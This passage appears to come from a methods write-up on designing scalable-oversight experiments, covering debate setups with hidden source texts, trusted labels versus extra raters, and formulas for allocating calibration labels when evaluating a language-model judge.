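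Hiding a source text from the overseer, as in the QuALITY debates, gives experimenters evidence that the overseer lacks. The text settles a question such as what date a document gives, but readers have to interpret the story to explain why a character acted as she did, and they may disagree with the answer key, as Michael and colleagues' debaters sometimes did. Because the overseer's disadvantage is a lack of access to information, this design also doesn't test whether people can supervise an AI when they can read all the evidence but don't understand it.

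### More trusted labels or more raters?

Using extra raters can be cheaper than buying trusted labels if the raters' errors are independent. In the earlier comparison of designs, an expert, an overseer and a language-model judge answering the same 100 questions gave a standard error of 5.8 points for the overseer's accuracy. With 100 trusted labels and no other raters, the standard error was 4.0 points. The three-rater design would need about 210 questions to match that, so it is cheaper if a trusted label costs more than about two ordinary expert labels. But when the overseer and the judge shared errors, the three-rater formula's estimate was seven points too high, and adding questions would not reduce that bias.

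None of these papers says how to divide a budget between trusted labels and ordinary ones. The variance of the efficient estimator implies a rule, though. Let r be the correlation between the cheap rater's agreement with the overseer and the overseer being right. The best share of questions to give a trusted label is:

share = √[(1 − r²) / r² × (cost of adding a question) / (cost of a trusted label)]

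Adding a question means paying for a verdict from the overseer and one from the cheap rater. For a 90% accurate expert in the running example, r² is 0.53. If a trusted label costs ten times as much as adding a question, about 30% of the questions should have one. A budget for 100 trusted labels would instead buy about 250 questions, 75 of them with trusted labels, and the standard error would fall from 4.0 points to 3.7. The gain is small, so experimenters lose little by spending the whole budget on trusted labels.

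Lee and colleagues do give a rule for dividing calibration labels between right and wrong items:

labels on wrong items / labels on right items ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

Here p is the share of test items that the judge accepts. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to estimate the error rates. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that accepts half the items, the rule puts 127 of 200 labels on wrong items. By their formulas, this narrows the 95% interval from about 21 points to 20. Experimenters can easily follow the rule with planted errors because they decide how many items are wrong. With an AI's ordinary answers, they don't know which items are wrong until they have labelled them.

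Lee and colleagues also report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points when this judge accepts 30% of the items. But a judge with 70% specificity would accept 30% of the items even if all of them were wrong. The estimated share of correct items is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off. When the judge accepts half the items, an interval of 10 points would take nearly 900 labels.
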